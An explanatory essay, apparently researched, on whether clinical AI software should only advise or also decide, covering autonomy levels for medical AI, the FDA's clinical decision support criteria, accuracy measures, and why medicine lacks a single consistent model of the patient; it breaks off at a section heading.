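# Decision support and decision making by AI in medicine: the case for keeping software advisory, and the evidence

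## What separates software that advises from software that decides

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a patient, or a recommendation, when they have to make a decision. The oldest kind follows rules written by experts, such as displaying a warning when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record shows a penicillin allergy. Later systems drew their rules from the records of past patients and produced risk scores or suggested diagnoses. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes a newer kind, the AI agent, which breaks a clinical goal into steps and carries out some of them, for instance by querying the patient's record or looking up a guideline. Software that can fill in a drug order can technically also send it, so someone has to decide whether it is allowed to.

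According to the advisory argument, medical software should advise but not decide, because medicine has no complete and consistent model of the patient from which a computer could work out the right action. Software that learns from data does without such a model, but it depends on assumptions that nobody can check for the particular patient being treated. On this view, a clinician should therefore decide whether to act on the software's output.

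Whether software advises or decides depends on who authorizes the action in each case. Decision support gives a clinician information or a recommendation and leaves the choice and the action to the clinician. Software makes the decision when its output takes effect for a patient without a clinician approving that case. This distinction doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. A few lines of arithmetic that directly set a drug pump's rate are making decisions, while a large language model that writes a ten-page treatment plan for a doctor to approve is giving advice.

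### Five levels of authority and one antibiotic order

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) divides the difference between advising and deciding into five levels. A hypothetical patient helps to distinguish them. He is 68, comes into hospital with pneumonia, and needs an antibiotic. His record mentions a rash after penicillin in childhood, and his blood tests show that his kidneys work poorly, which matters because the kidneys clear many drugs from the body.

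- A0, informational support. The software displays the hospital's pneumonia guideline, the allergy entry and the kidney results. The doctor picks a drug and writes the order.
- A1, advisory decision support. The software recommends levofloxacin, an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin, at a dose reduced for his kidneys. The doctor agrees or disagrees, and writes the order either way.
- A2, human-confirmed execution. The software fills in the order, with drug, dose and interval, and holds it. The pharmacy receives nothing until the doctor has read the order and signed it.
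- A3, bounded delegated action. The hospital has set limits, say adults with uncomplicated pneumonia and a short list of permitted drugs. Inside those limits the software sends the order. A doctor may see it in the record an hour later.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management. The software runs the whole course of treatment. It starts a drug, reads the laboratory cultures as they come in over the next days, switches to another drug if the bacteria turn out to be resistant, and stops when the man has recovered.

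Liu and Liu attach particular importance to two of the boundaries. On crossing from A1 to A2, software starts to prepare something that another system can execute, so they require a clinician's explicit, informed authorization for that case before release. On crossing from A2 to A3, the requirement falls away. Decision support therefore covers A0 to A2, and decision making covers A3 and A4. (A2 is the awkward one, since the software performs the last mechanical step. It performs it only on the doctor's word, though, and the choice stays where it was.)

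Some arrangements look like approval but do not meet A2's requirement for explicit, informed authorization. If the order for the man with pneumonia goes out after ten minutes unless the doctor cancels it, the system belongs at A3, because silence is not explicit authorization. It also belongs at A3 if the head of the department signs a protocol once for every pneumonia patient who fits a list of conditions, because she has authorized a class of cases without knowing about this man. The word "informed" is harder to apply. A doctor who clicks "approve" on forty orders without opening them has explicitly authorized each one but knows almost nothing about any of them. The system is nominally at A2, but in effect the software is deciding.

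Liu and Liu classify each task and its action within a particular workflow, rather than a whole product, so one program could order the man's follow-up blood test by itself (A3) but only suggest his antibiotic (A1). They also distinguish influence from authority. An A1 tool whose recommendation doctors follow 99 times in 100 has great influence but no authority to act. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* uses a different number of levels but ranks systems in much the same way, mainly by how much authority to execute people have delegated to them. A dental system that is highly capable of acting on its own still ranks low if a clinician has to approve every step.

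Other schemes start from how dangerous the task is. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes four tiers, the lowest of which, tier 0, contains work that physicians should not delegate at all, such as high-stakes judgments that are hard to verify or could cause irreversible harm. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* considers both agency and danger. It treats drafting orders for a clinician's approval and placing them autonomously as different degrees of agency, and it says human oversight does the most good before an action with serious or irreversible consequences, rather than as a nominal check at the end. A scheme based on danger helps a hospital choose a level of agency, but Liu and Liu's test is clearer for identifying the level a given arrangement already has.

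Most clinical software in use still advises rather than decides. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes current deployments of clinical agents as substantially human-supervised, and Dinc and Ardic report that agents mostly do preparatory work, such as gathering information, while clinicians make the final decision. One exception is a pilot program in Utah in which software renews prescriptions without a physician reviewing the individual renewal, described in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*.

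### Where US law draws the line

American law reaches the same territory by way of the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates drugs and medical devices, oversees software that counts as a device and can require a maker to obtain its authorization before selling it. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed some clinical decision support from that definition. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, list the four criteria. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all of them:

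1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements of the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information, about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
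4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the recommendation in deciding about an individual patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 cover the software's inputs. A single blood glucose result from the laboratory is medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, and software that analyzes that stream is a device. Criterion 3 requires the software to make its recommendations to a professional. Software that sends an antibiotic order straight to the pharmacy makes no recommendation, so no software at A3 or A4 that treats patients could meet this criterion.

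Criterion 4 comes closest to the advisory argument, because Congress made the exemption depend on a clinician being able to check the software's work. The FDA explains how it reads the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance it issued on January 6, 2026 and re-issued with changes on January 29. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the later text, lists what a clinician should be able to see. Under the guidance, the maker should state the software's purpose, the patients it is meant for and the inputs it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language how it developed the method, what data it used and how the method performed in validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the patients studied resemble their own. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag what is unknown, such as a missing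 or corrupted value. For the man with pneumonia, a recommendation of levofloxacin would come with the allergy entry, the kidney result, the guideline behind the choice and a note that, say, his heart tracing is not on file.

The FDA treats software for urgent decisions differently because checking takes time. A program that estimates someone's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape oversight, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Faruq and Deoras also list as a device any software that searches patient information for signs of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and sounds an alarm. The agency's stated reason is automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a suggestion from an automated system. A clinician may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no prompt came, and the agency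 holds that the bias grows in urgent situations, when there is too little time to weigh other information. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026), told its clients on January 21 that the FDA had removed its discussion of automation bias from the guidance, but the January 29 text includes one.

The FDA's largest change in January 2026 concerned software that gives a single recommendation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* recounts that under the 2022 guidance, a program was a device if it produced one specific answer instead of a list of options. A maker whose software found only one suitable drug therefore seemed to need to add alternatives. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the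 other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The exception does not apply if the program also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

This step is smaller than it may appear, because the FDA still holds that a specific output or directive fails criterion 3. As the law firm Covington pointed out in a note on the new guidance, the agency kept its reading of the statute but chose not to enforce it in these cases, and it did not define "clinically appropriate." A maker therefore has to guess whether levofloxacin was the only appropriate drug for the man or just the best of three. The agency also did not write separate rules for AI. On Arnold & Porter's reading, the test is whether the clinician can understand the basis of the recommendation, whatever technique produced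 it.

The legal distinction is therefore similar to the distinction between advising and deciding, but not identical. A sepsis alarm only advises, since a nurse or doctor still has to act on it, but it is legally a device. The FDA oversees devices and can authorize them, so this classification does not prohibit the software. The law classifies software by whether a clinician can realistically check its advice. The four criteria do not settle whether software may ever act without such a check.

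### What it means for learning software to be accurate

Much of the argument for keeping software advisory is about learning systems, which include language models. A learning system's rule for turning inputs into outputs is fitted to a set of records, called the training data. Each record holds facts about a patient and, in the usual setup for diagnosis, a label, the recorded answer that the system is trained to reproduce. For a pneumonia tool, the label might be the diagnosis that doctors entered at discharge. A new patient has no label yet, and the system's output for that patient is a prediction.

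Developers measure accuracy on patients whose records they kept out of the training data. Suppose they try a tool for detecting bacterial pneumonia on 1,000 people who came to an emergency department with cough and fever, and that 100 of them turn out to have the disease. (The numbers are made up.)

| | Bacterial pneumonia | No bacterial pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 90 | 180 | 270 |
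| Tool does not flag the patient | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. But a doctor seeing a flagged patient needs to know what share of flagged patients have the disease, which here is 90 out of 270, or one in three. That share depends on how common the disease is. In a clinic where only 20 of 1,000 such patients have bacterial pneumonia, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 18 patients with the disease and 196 without it, so only about one in twelve flagged patients would have it.

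Many tools give a probability instead of a yes or no, and someone then picks the cutoff above which the tool flags a patient. A lower cutoff catches more sick patients but also flags more healthy ones, so sensitivity goes up and specificity usually goes down. Calibration measures how well the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the disease. If the tool in the table had reported a 60% risk for each of its 270 flagged patients, 162 of them should have been sick, but only 90 were. The tool would be badly calibrated, even though its sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged.

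Good calibration is not enough either. If 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, a program that gives every patient a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated for the group but cannot tell the sick patients from the healthy ones.

All of these measures are frequencies in a group, but the 68-year-old man is one person, who either has bacterial pneumonia or does not. Applying the tool's error rate to him assumes that, in every respect that affects the error, he resembles the thousand people on whom the developers measured it.

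### The advisory argument in four premises

Parts of the argument turn up in medicine, statistics and the study of how people work with machines, and the people who defend one part do not always accept the others. Reconstructed as a single line of reasoning, it runs:

1. Acting on a patient without a clinician's review requires one of two things: a model from which the right action follows, or a learned rule whose error is known for this patient.
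2. Medicine has no such model.
3. The error estimate of a learned rule rests on assumptions that cannot be verified for this patient.
4. A clinician's review catches enough of the errors.

Medical software should only advise. In Liu and Liu's terms, it may go as far as A2, provided the approval is informed.

Premises 1 and 2 refer to a self-consistent model of the patient, which would be one set of variables and laws that describes the whole patient, contains no contradictions and predicts the effect of any treatment. With such a model, software could use data on the man's kidneys, lungs, allergy and bacteria to calculate what each antibiotic would do to him and choose the best. Without one, software can use a rule learned from other patients with pneumonia. Premise 3 is about applying that rule to him. He may differ from those patients in something the record does not contain, or his hospital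 may see different bacteria from the hospitals that supplied the training data.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that software acting alone lacks the required justification, but they do not show that advice is any better. A doctor who copied every recommendation would pass on every error, leaving the patient no safer than if the software had sent the order. The argument therefore depends on premise 4, and the word "enough" in that premise needs a definition. Review takes time, and a clinician can overrule a correct recommendation as well as a wrong one. The sensible reading is that review must prevent more harm than it causes, compared with letting the software act.

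Evidence bears on the four premises in different ways. Premise 1 is a standard for what justifies acting on a patient. No experiment can confirm it, though one can ask whether medicine holds anyone else to it. Premise 2 is an empirical claim about the present state of medical science, and it could be true of the whole patient but false of some narrow task. Premise 3 is partly empirical. That an error estimate needs assumptions is a matter of statistics, but researchers can measure how often those assumptions fail in hospitals, and how badly. Premise 4 is entirely empirical, and trials that compare clinicians working with and without software, or with correct and incorrect advice, provide direct evidence about it.

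The conclusion is also stricter than much of the profession's own guidance. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, reports that the association wants clinical authority for AI to be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance," which means authority can grow with the evidence. Liu and Liu hold that A1 or A2 may remain the appropriate level and that more autonomy is optional, which leaves A3 open for some tasks. The advisory argument rules out A3 for all tasks, so it needs premises 2 and 3 to hold for every task in medicine. Premise 2 has to be established first, because nobody would need to rely on a learned rule if they had a model that yielded the right action.

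## Why medicine has no single consistent model of the patient

An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a heavier truck before anyone drives one across, and two engineers who start from the same measurements get the same answer. A self-consistent model of the patient would let a doctor predict how a 68-year-old man with pneumonia would respond to each antibiotic before prescribing it. The model's laws would have to be consistent with each other, so that if a drug cleared his lungs but strained his kidneys, a lung specialist and a kidney specialist would calculate the same overall outcome.

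Premise 2 of the advisory argument is that medicine has no single consistent model of the patient. Hardly anyone disputes this for the patient as a whole. But software that acts alone usually does one narrow job, so it also matters what medicine's partial models cover.

### A partial model that works: glucose and insulin

The body keeps blood glucose within a narrow range, largely through insulin, a hormone that the pancreas releases when glucose rises. In type 2 diabetes the tissues respond weakly to insulin, and researchers wanted to measure that response in a living person. In *Origins and History of the Minimal Model of Glucose Regulation*, Bergman (2021) recounts how he and Claudio Cobelli worked in 1979 to find the simplest equations that fitted the physiology known at the time, and called the result the minimal model. According to *Dimensional analysis of MINMOD leads to definition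 of the disposition index*, it was the least complex mathematical description that could explain how insulin relates to the disappearance of glucose.

The model describes a three-hour test. A person who has fasted overnight receives an injection of glucose into a vein, 300 milligrams for each kilogram of body weight. Staff then draw blood, every few minutes at first and less often later, and measure glucose and insulin in each sample. Two equations connect the measurements:

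dG/dt = −(p1 + X)·G + p1·Gb

dX/dt = −p2·X + p3·(I − Ib)

Here dG/dt is the rate at which G is changing at a given moment, and dX/dt is the same for X.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| t | Time since the injection | minutes |
| G | Glucose concentration in the blood at time t | mmol/L |
| Gb | The person's resting glucose, before the injection | mmol/L |
| I | Insulin concentration in the blood at time t | pmol/L |
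| Ib | The person's resting insulin | pmol/L |
| X | Strength of insulin's effect on glucose at time t | per minute |
| p1 | Glucose effectiveness: how fast glucose returns to its resting level without extra insulin | per minute |
| p2 | How fast insulin's effect fades | per minute |
| p3 | How fast the effect builds up for each unit of insulin above the resting level | per minute² per pmol/L |

Multiplied out, the first equation is dG/dt = −p1·(G − Gb) − X·G. The first term moves glucose back toward its resting level, and does so faster the further away it is. The second term removes glucose at a rate that depends on the amount of glucose and on X, the strength of insulin's action. In the other equation, insulin above its resting level raises X, which fades once the excess insulin has gone. Before the injection, G equals Gb, I equals Ib and X is zero, so both rates of change are zero.

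The model includes X because insulin acts with a delay. Bergman and Cobelli could not reproduce the measured curves if insulin in the blood took effect at once, so they assumed that it first had to enter a "remote compartment," the fluid between the cells. If the insulin level stays constant for long enough, X settles at (p3/p2)·(I − Ib). The ratio p3/p2 is therefore the person's insulin sensitivity, which the researchers wanted to measure.

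*Lipid Composition of Cell Membranes and Its Relevance in Type 2 Diabetes* gives an average glucose effectiveness of 0.021 per minute and a typical insulin sensitivity of about 0.00051 per minute for each milliunit per litre (mU/L) of insulin. If insulin stays 70 mU/L above its resting level, X settles at about 0.036, so insulin accounts for 63% of the restoring effect and glucose itself for 37%. If this person's glucose is 15 mmol/L and the resting level is 5 mmol/L, glucose then falls by 0.057 × 15 − 0.021 × 5, or 0.75 mmol/L per minute. With no extra insulin, it would fall by only 0.21 mmol/L per minute.

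The model turns a table of blood results into a few physiologically meaningful numbers, and researchers have used it for more than forty years. It is still much less settled than the mechanics of a bridge. Its developers write, in *Pancreatic β cell function versus insulin resistance*, that a single test was enough to estimate all the important regulatory parameters. Panunzi, Palumbo and De Gaetano (2007), in *A discrete Single Delay Model for the Intra-Venous Glucose Tolerance Test*, fitted the model to tests on 40 healthy volunteers and obtained a usably precise estimate of insulin sensitivity for only 20. A difference in the tests may explain part of the gap, since the developers' version adds an injection of insulin after the glucose, while Panunzi and colleagues used glucose alone. Panunzi and colleagues were also promoting a rival model, which gave a usable figure for all 40.

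The rival model contradicts the minimal model about how the body works. Bergman reports that fitting the measurements required both a delay in insulin's action and a direct effect of glucose on its own removal. Panunzi and colleagues compared four versions of their model, with and without those two features, using a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra constants. The version with neither feature scored best. In that version, the delay is in the pancreas, which responds late to rising glucose. Even for two substances in the blood of healthy volunteers, researchers have rival models that fit the measurements tolerably well but imply different causes.

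The minimal model also leaves out a great deal:

- The two equations do not predict insulin, but take the measured insulin curve as given. *A Survey of Insulin-Dependent Diabetes* includes a third equation for it, dI/dt = γ·(G − h)·t − n·I, in which the pancreas releases insulin when glucose exceeds a threshold h, and the body clears it at rate n. Because of the factor t, the calculated release would go on growing for as long as glucose stayed above h, which no pancreas could manage.
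- Food and exercise are missing. To follow a person through an ordinary day, *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas* adds a single term that lumps together meals, exercise and every other disturbance.
- The body has no parts. *Modeling the effect of the cephalic phase of insulin secretion* describes the model as treating the whole body as one compartment, so the liver and the muscles have no equations of their own.
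- Other hormones that raise glucose, such as glucagon and adrenaline, do not appear.
- The constants p1, p2 and p3 stay fixed throughout the test. Infection makes tissues less sensitive to insulin, so if the man with pneumonia had diabetes, his constants would shift as he fell ill and again as he recovered. The equations do not give the size of the shift.

The model is still useful for its purpose, and some insulin pumps now use related equations to help set doses automatically. Its omissions matter when someone wants to join it to other models. A model of the kidneys or of infection would need to specify how p1, p2 and p3 change, and nobody has written down laws that do this for any patient.

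### Digital twins, and small models built for one case

The most ambitious attempt to join partial models together is the digital twin. A report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine gives an influential definition of a digital twin as a virtual copy of one particular thing, such as a jet engine or a person, that takes in new data from the original, predicts how it will behave and informs decisions about it. Under this definition, a model of the average heart is not a digital twin, and neither is a model of one patient's heart that nobody updates after the first scan.

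Few medical digital twins meet that definition. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications and usage patterns* (Tudor et al., 2025) examined 149 studies and found that only 18, about 12%, met all of the Academies' criteria. Many of the rest described models of an individual that were not updated with new data.

The digital twins that do help patients cover one function. *Human-machine co-adaptation to automated insulin delivery* (Kovatchev et al., 2025) reports a six-month trial in which people with type 1 diabetes each had a twin of their own glucose metabolism, with nothing in it about their lungs or joints. Every two weeks, software used the twin to adjust the person's insulin pump settings, and users could replay past days to see what a different choice would have done. Seventy-two people completed the trial, and their time in the target glucose range rose from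 72% to 77%.

Models of individual organs might eventually be combined into a model of the whole patient. *Disease Labeling via Machine Learning* (BenBassat, 2019) points to the Physiome Project, which develops shared standards and databases for computer models of human organs. These standards make it possible to connect two models, but the laws that govern the connection, such as how much a given infection changes insulin sensitivity, still have to come from physiology.

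Collins, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures*, think a comprehensive model is out of reach in practice. It would have to contain the entire medical literature and what doctors know but have never published, and take account of details such as a patient's passing remark about shoveling snow. Even if it existed, calculating probabilities across all of it would quickly become intractable. They propose building a small model for each case instead.

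The system starts from a written description of a patient. A language model translates each sentence into code, picks out the conditions that might be relevant and writes a short program containing estimates of how likely each condition is and how often it causes each symptom. Conventional statistical software then runs the program. It generates many imaginary patients, discards those who do not match the description and counts the conditions among the rest.

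One test case is a teenager named Sean who has chest pain, feels lightheaded and hears a clicking or crunching noise from his chest. The second and third columns below are one generated program's numbers for a teenage athlete. The last column is their product, rescaled to add up to 100%, with the noise as the only symptom counted.

| Condition | Weight before the noise | Chance of the noise with this condition | Probability after the noise |
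|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.03% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.01 | 0.9 | 30% |
| Sports injury | 0.1 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3% |

Before the noise, the same weights give a collapsed lung a probability of about 5%. A doctor can follow how the figure rose to 30%, change any number she thinks is wrong and run the program again, which she can't do with a language model that only states a diagnosis.

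The numbers came from the language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, and Collins and colleagues say it is unclear whether they match medical knowledge. The physician among them found most of the results sensible but thought the probability of a heart attack was far too high in two of the four cases. The system is also inconsistent from one run to the next. It wrote 20 programs for each case, of which between 8 and 15 worked, and for Sean's clicking chest only 4 of the 10 working programs included a collapsed lung. The researchers averaged over the programs. Each program is consistent with the laws of probability, but different programs for the same boy contain different diseases, so the system has no single model of the patient even within one case.

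### Definitions that committees revise

A consistent model needs variables with fixed meanings, but many of medicine's most important terms lack them. Sepsis is a well-documented example, because its definition has changed.

In 1991 a consensus conference of American specialists defined sepsis as an infection with at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast heartbeat, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. A second conference, in 2001, kept the idea but added a long list of signs. In 2016 an international task force replaced the definition with Sepsis-3, which defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to infection. Doctors identify it by a rise of at least two points on a scale that grades how badly six organ systems are working.

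Suppose the man with pneumonia has a temperature of 38.5°C and a heart rate of 100, and his kidneys are no worse than they were last year. He has sepsis under the 1991 definition but not under the 2016 definition, because none of his organs has deteriorated.

There were good reasons to revise the definition. *Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome Criteria in Defining Severe Sepsis* (Kaukonen and colleagues, 2015) found that about one in eight intensive care patients with an infection and a failing organ showed fewer than two of the four signs, so the old rule missed them. But the new definition did not replace the old one everywhere, so there was still no single model of sepsis. Since 2015, American hospitals have had to report how well they follow a federal protocol for treating sepsis, which kept using the older signs after 2016.

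A team at Duke University faced this problem when it built Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis in the emergency department. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team had to choose a definition of sepsis for the software to predict, although the profession had not agreed on one. Different definitions identify different patients. When sepsis experts from across the United States reviewed the same cases, they often could not agree on which patients had sepsis.

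### Guidelines that conflict in one patient

Clinical guidelines are the closest thing medicine has to laws of treatment. An expert panel reviews the trials for one disease and states what a doctor should do. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) asked what happens when a doctor follows several guidelines for the same patient.

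Researchers applied the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five common conditions, all of moderate severity: high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. She would take 12 medicines in 19 doses a day, at five different times, which would cost $406 a month at the prices of the time. She would also have a long list of instructions about diet, exercise and monitoring.

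Some of the drugs also work against each other. The naproxen she takes for her painful joints can raise blood pressure and weaken the drugs that lower it. The hydrochlorothiazide she takes for her blood pressure can raise blood glucose and so make her diabetes harder to control. She also takes lisinopril for her blood pressure, and doctors know that these three drugs together can harm the kidneys, especially in old people, although each is a reasonable choice for the disease it treats.

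A self-consistent model would predict how she would fare with and without each of the 12 drugs, and show which to drop. The guidelines could not do this because the trials behind them mostly tested one treatment for one disease, often in people younger and healthier than she was. Boyd and colleagues found that most of the guidelines they examined did not discuss how to apply their recommendations to older patients with several diseases. In a 2016 guideline on patients with several conditions, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidelines for England, warned doctors that the evidence behind single-disease guidelines often comes from people who have only that disease. The warning is sound, but doctors must still use their own judgment to decide which recommendation to set aside.

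Software can find some of these conflicts more reliably than a busy doctor can. A program with a list of dangerous combinations will flag naproxen with lisinopril every time. But deciding whether relief from the woman's joint pain is worth the risk to her kidneys requires knowing how much naproxen would relieve her pain, how much it would affect her kidneys, and how much the pain matters to her.

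### Labels on which experts disagree

A model of the patient would have to start from recorded findings and diagnoses, but these can depend on who records them. *A giant with feet of clay* (Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini, 2018) collects studies in which qualified people recorded the same thing differently.

Researchers usually measure agreement with a number called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two specialists look at 100 photographs, each calls half of them diseased, and they agree on 80. If they had guessed at random, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa is their improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff recommends relying only on data that score above 0.8 on such measures.

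Many medical judgments fall well short of that. For diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that is a major cause of blindness, Cabitza and colleagues cite kappa values of 0.27 to 0.34 among eye-care providers and 0.58 to 0.63 among retina specialists. Examining skin samples under the microscope is usually the most trusted test for skin cancer, but pathologists who did this with difficult samples reached values from 0.31 to 0.80. In another study, three radiologists looked for stone fragments on plain abdominal X-rays. Their reports differed in 52% of cases, and on a second reading radiologists contradicted their own first reports in 24%.

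Some of this disagreement is ordinary error that more training or a second reader would reduce. The study of skin samples used deliberately chosen hard cases, so its lower figures do not describe routine work. But for some conditions, specialists disagree because they apply different standards. An orthopedic surgeon may diagnose carpal tunnel syndrome, a squeezed nerve at the wrist, by examining the hand, while a neurologist measures how well the nerve conducts electricity. The two methods do not always identify the same patients, and no third method settles which is right. Cabitza and colleagues object to calling such cases misclassified, because the word implies that a correct classification exists.

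Record keeping then hides the doubt. Under the official American coding rules quoted by Cabitza and colleagues, a hospital that discharges a patient with a "probable" or "suspected" disease, such as pneumonia, records it as if it were established. They also describe a study of older people admitted with pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, all of which cause breathlessness. Doctors regularly treated these patients for two or more of the conditions at the same time, whatever the main diagnosis was. The record of the 68-year-old man could easily contain only the word "pneumonia," even if his doctor was unsure between two diseases and treated him accordingly. Software trained on such labels learns from the recorded diagnosis, which omits that uncertainty.

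Even a diagnosis that every expert agrees on may not determine treatment. BenBassat points out that two patients can share a correct diagnosis but need different care because of complications or drugs that one of them cannot take. He estimates that a typical disorder has 30 to 90 relevant findings, few of which are always present or always absent. If 60 of them can each be present or absent, there are 2^60 possible combinations, more than a billion billion. Most of these make no difference to treatment, but the ones that do are too numerous for guidelines to list.

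### Standard treatments that turned out not to work

If doctors could compute the effect of a treatment, trials would rarely overturn treatments they already used. Vinay Prasad, an American oncologist, and his colleagues counted what they call medical reversals, cases in which a well-conducted study finds that an established practice is no better than an older or simpler one, or than doing nothing.

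*A Decade of Reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of 2,044 articles, 1,344 tested a medical practice, and 363 of those tested an established one. The results contradicted the established practice in 146 cases (40%), supported it in 138 (38%) and were inconclusive in 79 (22%). Herrera-Perez, Prasad and colleagues later searched more than 3,000 randomized trials in three leading journals for *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (2019).

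The 40% figure does not apply to medicine as a whole, because researchers tend to test established practices they already doubt, not ones like setting a broken leg, and a leading journal is more likely to publish a surprising result. Even so, one journal published 146 reversals in ten years, which means that doctors had often adopted treatments because of persuasive reasoning that missed something important.

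Glucose control in intensive care is a good example because the physiology is comparatively well understood. Seriously ill patients often have high blood glucose, which does harm. In 2001, a trial in one Belgian surgical unit found that using insulin to keep glucose close to normal saved lives, and many hospitals adopted the practice. But in 2009 the NICE-SUGAR trial, with about 6,000 patients in several countries, found that 27.5% of patients under tight control died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of those with a looser target. A model like Bergman's can help calculate how much insulin will bring a patient to a chosen glucose level, but it doesn't include survival, so doctors could not have used it to find out that the tighter target was worse.

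Reversals support premise 2, but they also weaken the idea that medicine needs a single consistent model of the patient. The trials that exposed the errors compared outcomes in two groups, which required no theory of the whole patient. Doctors could act on the results without knowing what explained them.

### Whether the missing model is impossible or just unfinished

Everything so far could be a description of a young science. Some philosophers think the gap is permanent.

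In *Toward a Theory of Medical Fallibility*, Gorovitz and MacIntyre (1976) argue that medical mistakes have a third source besides the two usually recognized, which are gaps in scientific knowledge and doctors' failure to apply what is known. They call it necessary fallibility, and it would remain even with perfect science and perfect diligence. Scientific laws describe what things of a kind have in common, but a doctor has to know about one particular patient, who has his own history and lives in surroundings that keep acting on him. Gorovitz and MacIntyre compare patients in this respect to hurricanes. Knowing how hurricanes generally behave does not guarantee that nothing unusual is affecting this one, so a prediction about an individual hurricane or patient can still be wrong.

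A critic can reply that this is still ignorance. If the man with pneumonia reacts badly to levofloxacin, some fact about his body explains it, and a doctor who had known that fact and the law connecting it to the drug would have predicted the reaction. The reply is correct in principle, but in practice nobody can list in advance all the facts that might matter and then measure them. The argument for necessary fallibility does not establish how large the remaining error must be. Forecasters have cut the average error of three-day hurricane track predictions by well over half since the 1970s, and officials order evacuations based on those predictions. The argument also applies to every predictor. A doctor's knowledge of the man is fallible for the same reason as a computer's, so the argument alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

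In *Aiming AI at a Moving Target* (2020), Nadin makes the stronger claim that the changes of living things are "undecidable," a term he takes from the logician Kurt Gödel. He uses it to describe a subject that allows no complete and consistent description. If medicine were undecidable in Gödel's sense, no amount of research could produce a self-consistent model of the patient.

In 1931 Gödel proved that if a consistent set of axioms can be listed by a computer and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some statement in the language of those axioms can be neither proved nor refuted from them. To apply this result to medicine, someone would have to write down the axioms for a patient, show that they contain arithmetic, and identify a statement about the patient that they leave open. That statement would also have to matter to the patient's care, since a clinician can calculate a dose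 of levofloxacin even if some statement about whole numbers is unprovable.

Nadin supplies no such axioms. He says that Gödel defined the term "in a different context" and refers readers to his own 2013 work for the detail. He also claims that nonliving things can be described completely and consistently and that only living things cannot, which the mathematics does not support. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop, and a computer is not alive. Programmers can still prove that particular programs stop, because a problem that is undecidable in general can be easy in many individual cases. Nadin's use of the term is an analogy and does not prove anything about medicine.

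Nadin's observations about patients do not depend on Gödel, and some of them are good. Physicists studying a falling stone need the same few variables throughout, whereas the number of variables needed to describe a living body changes as the body does. Until recently, doctors left out gut bacteria altogether. Measuring patients can also alter them. For example, people's blood pressure may change because they are watching the monitor. These are reasons to expect that a complete model will stay out of reach for a long time, but they are weaker reasons to oppose narrow automation. Nadin himself accepts that cardiac pacemakers, which act on the heart without anyone's approval, have saved many lives. A pacemaker needs a workable account of heart rhythm but no complete description of the rest of the patient.

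### Clinicians treat patients without the model too

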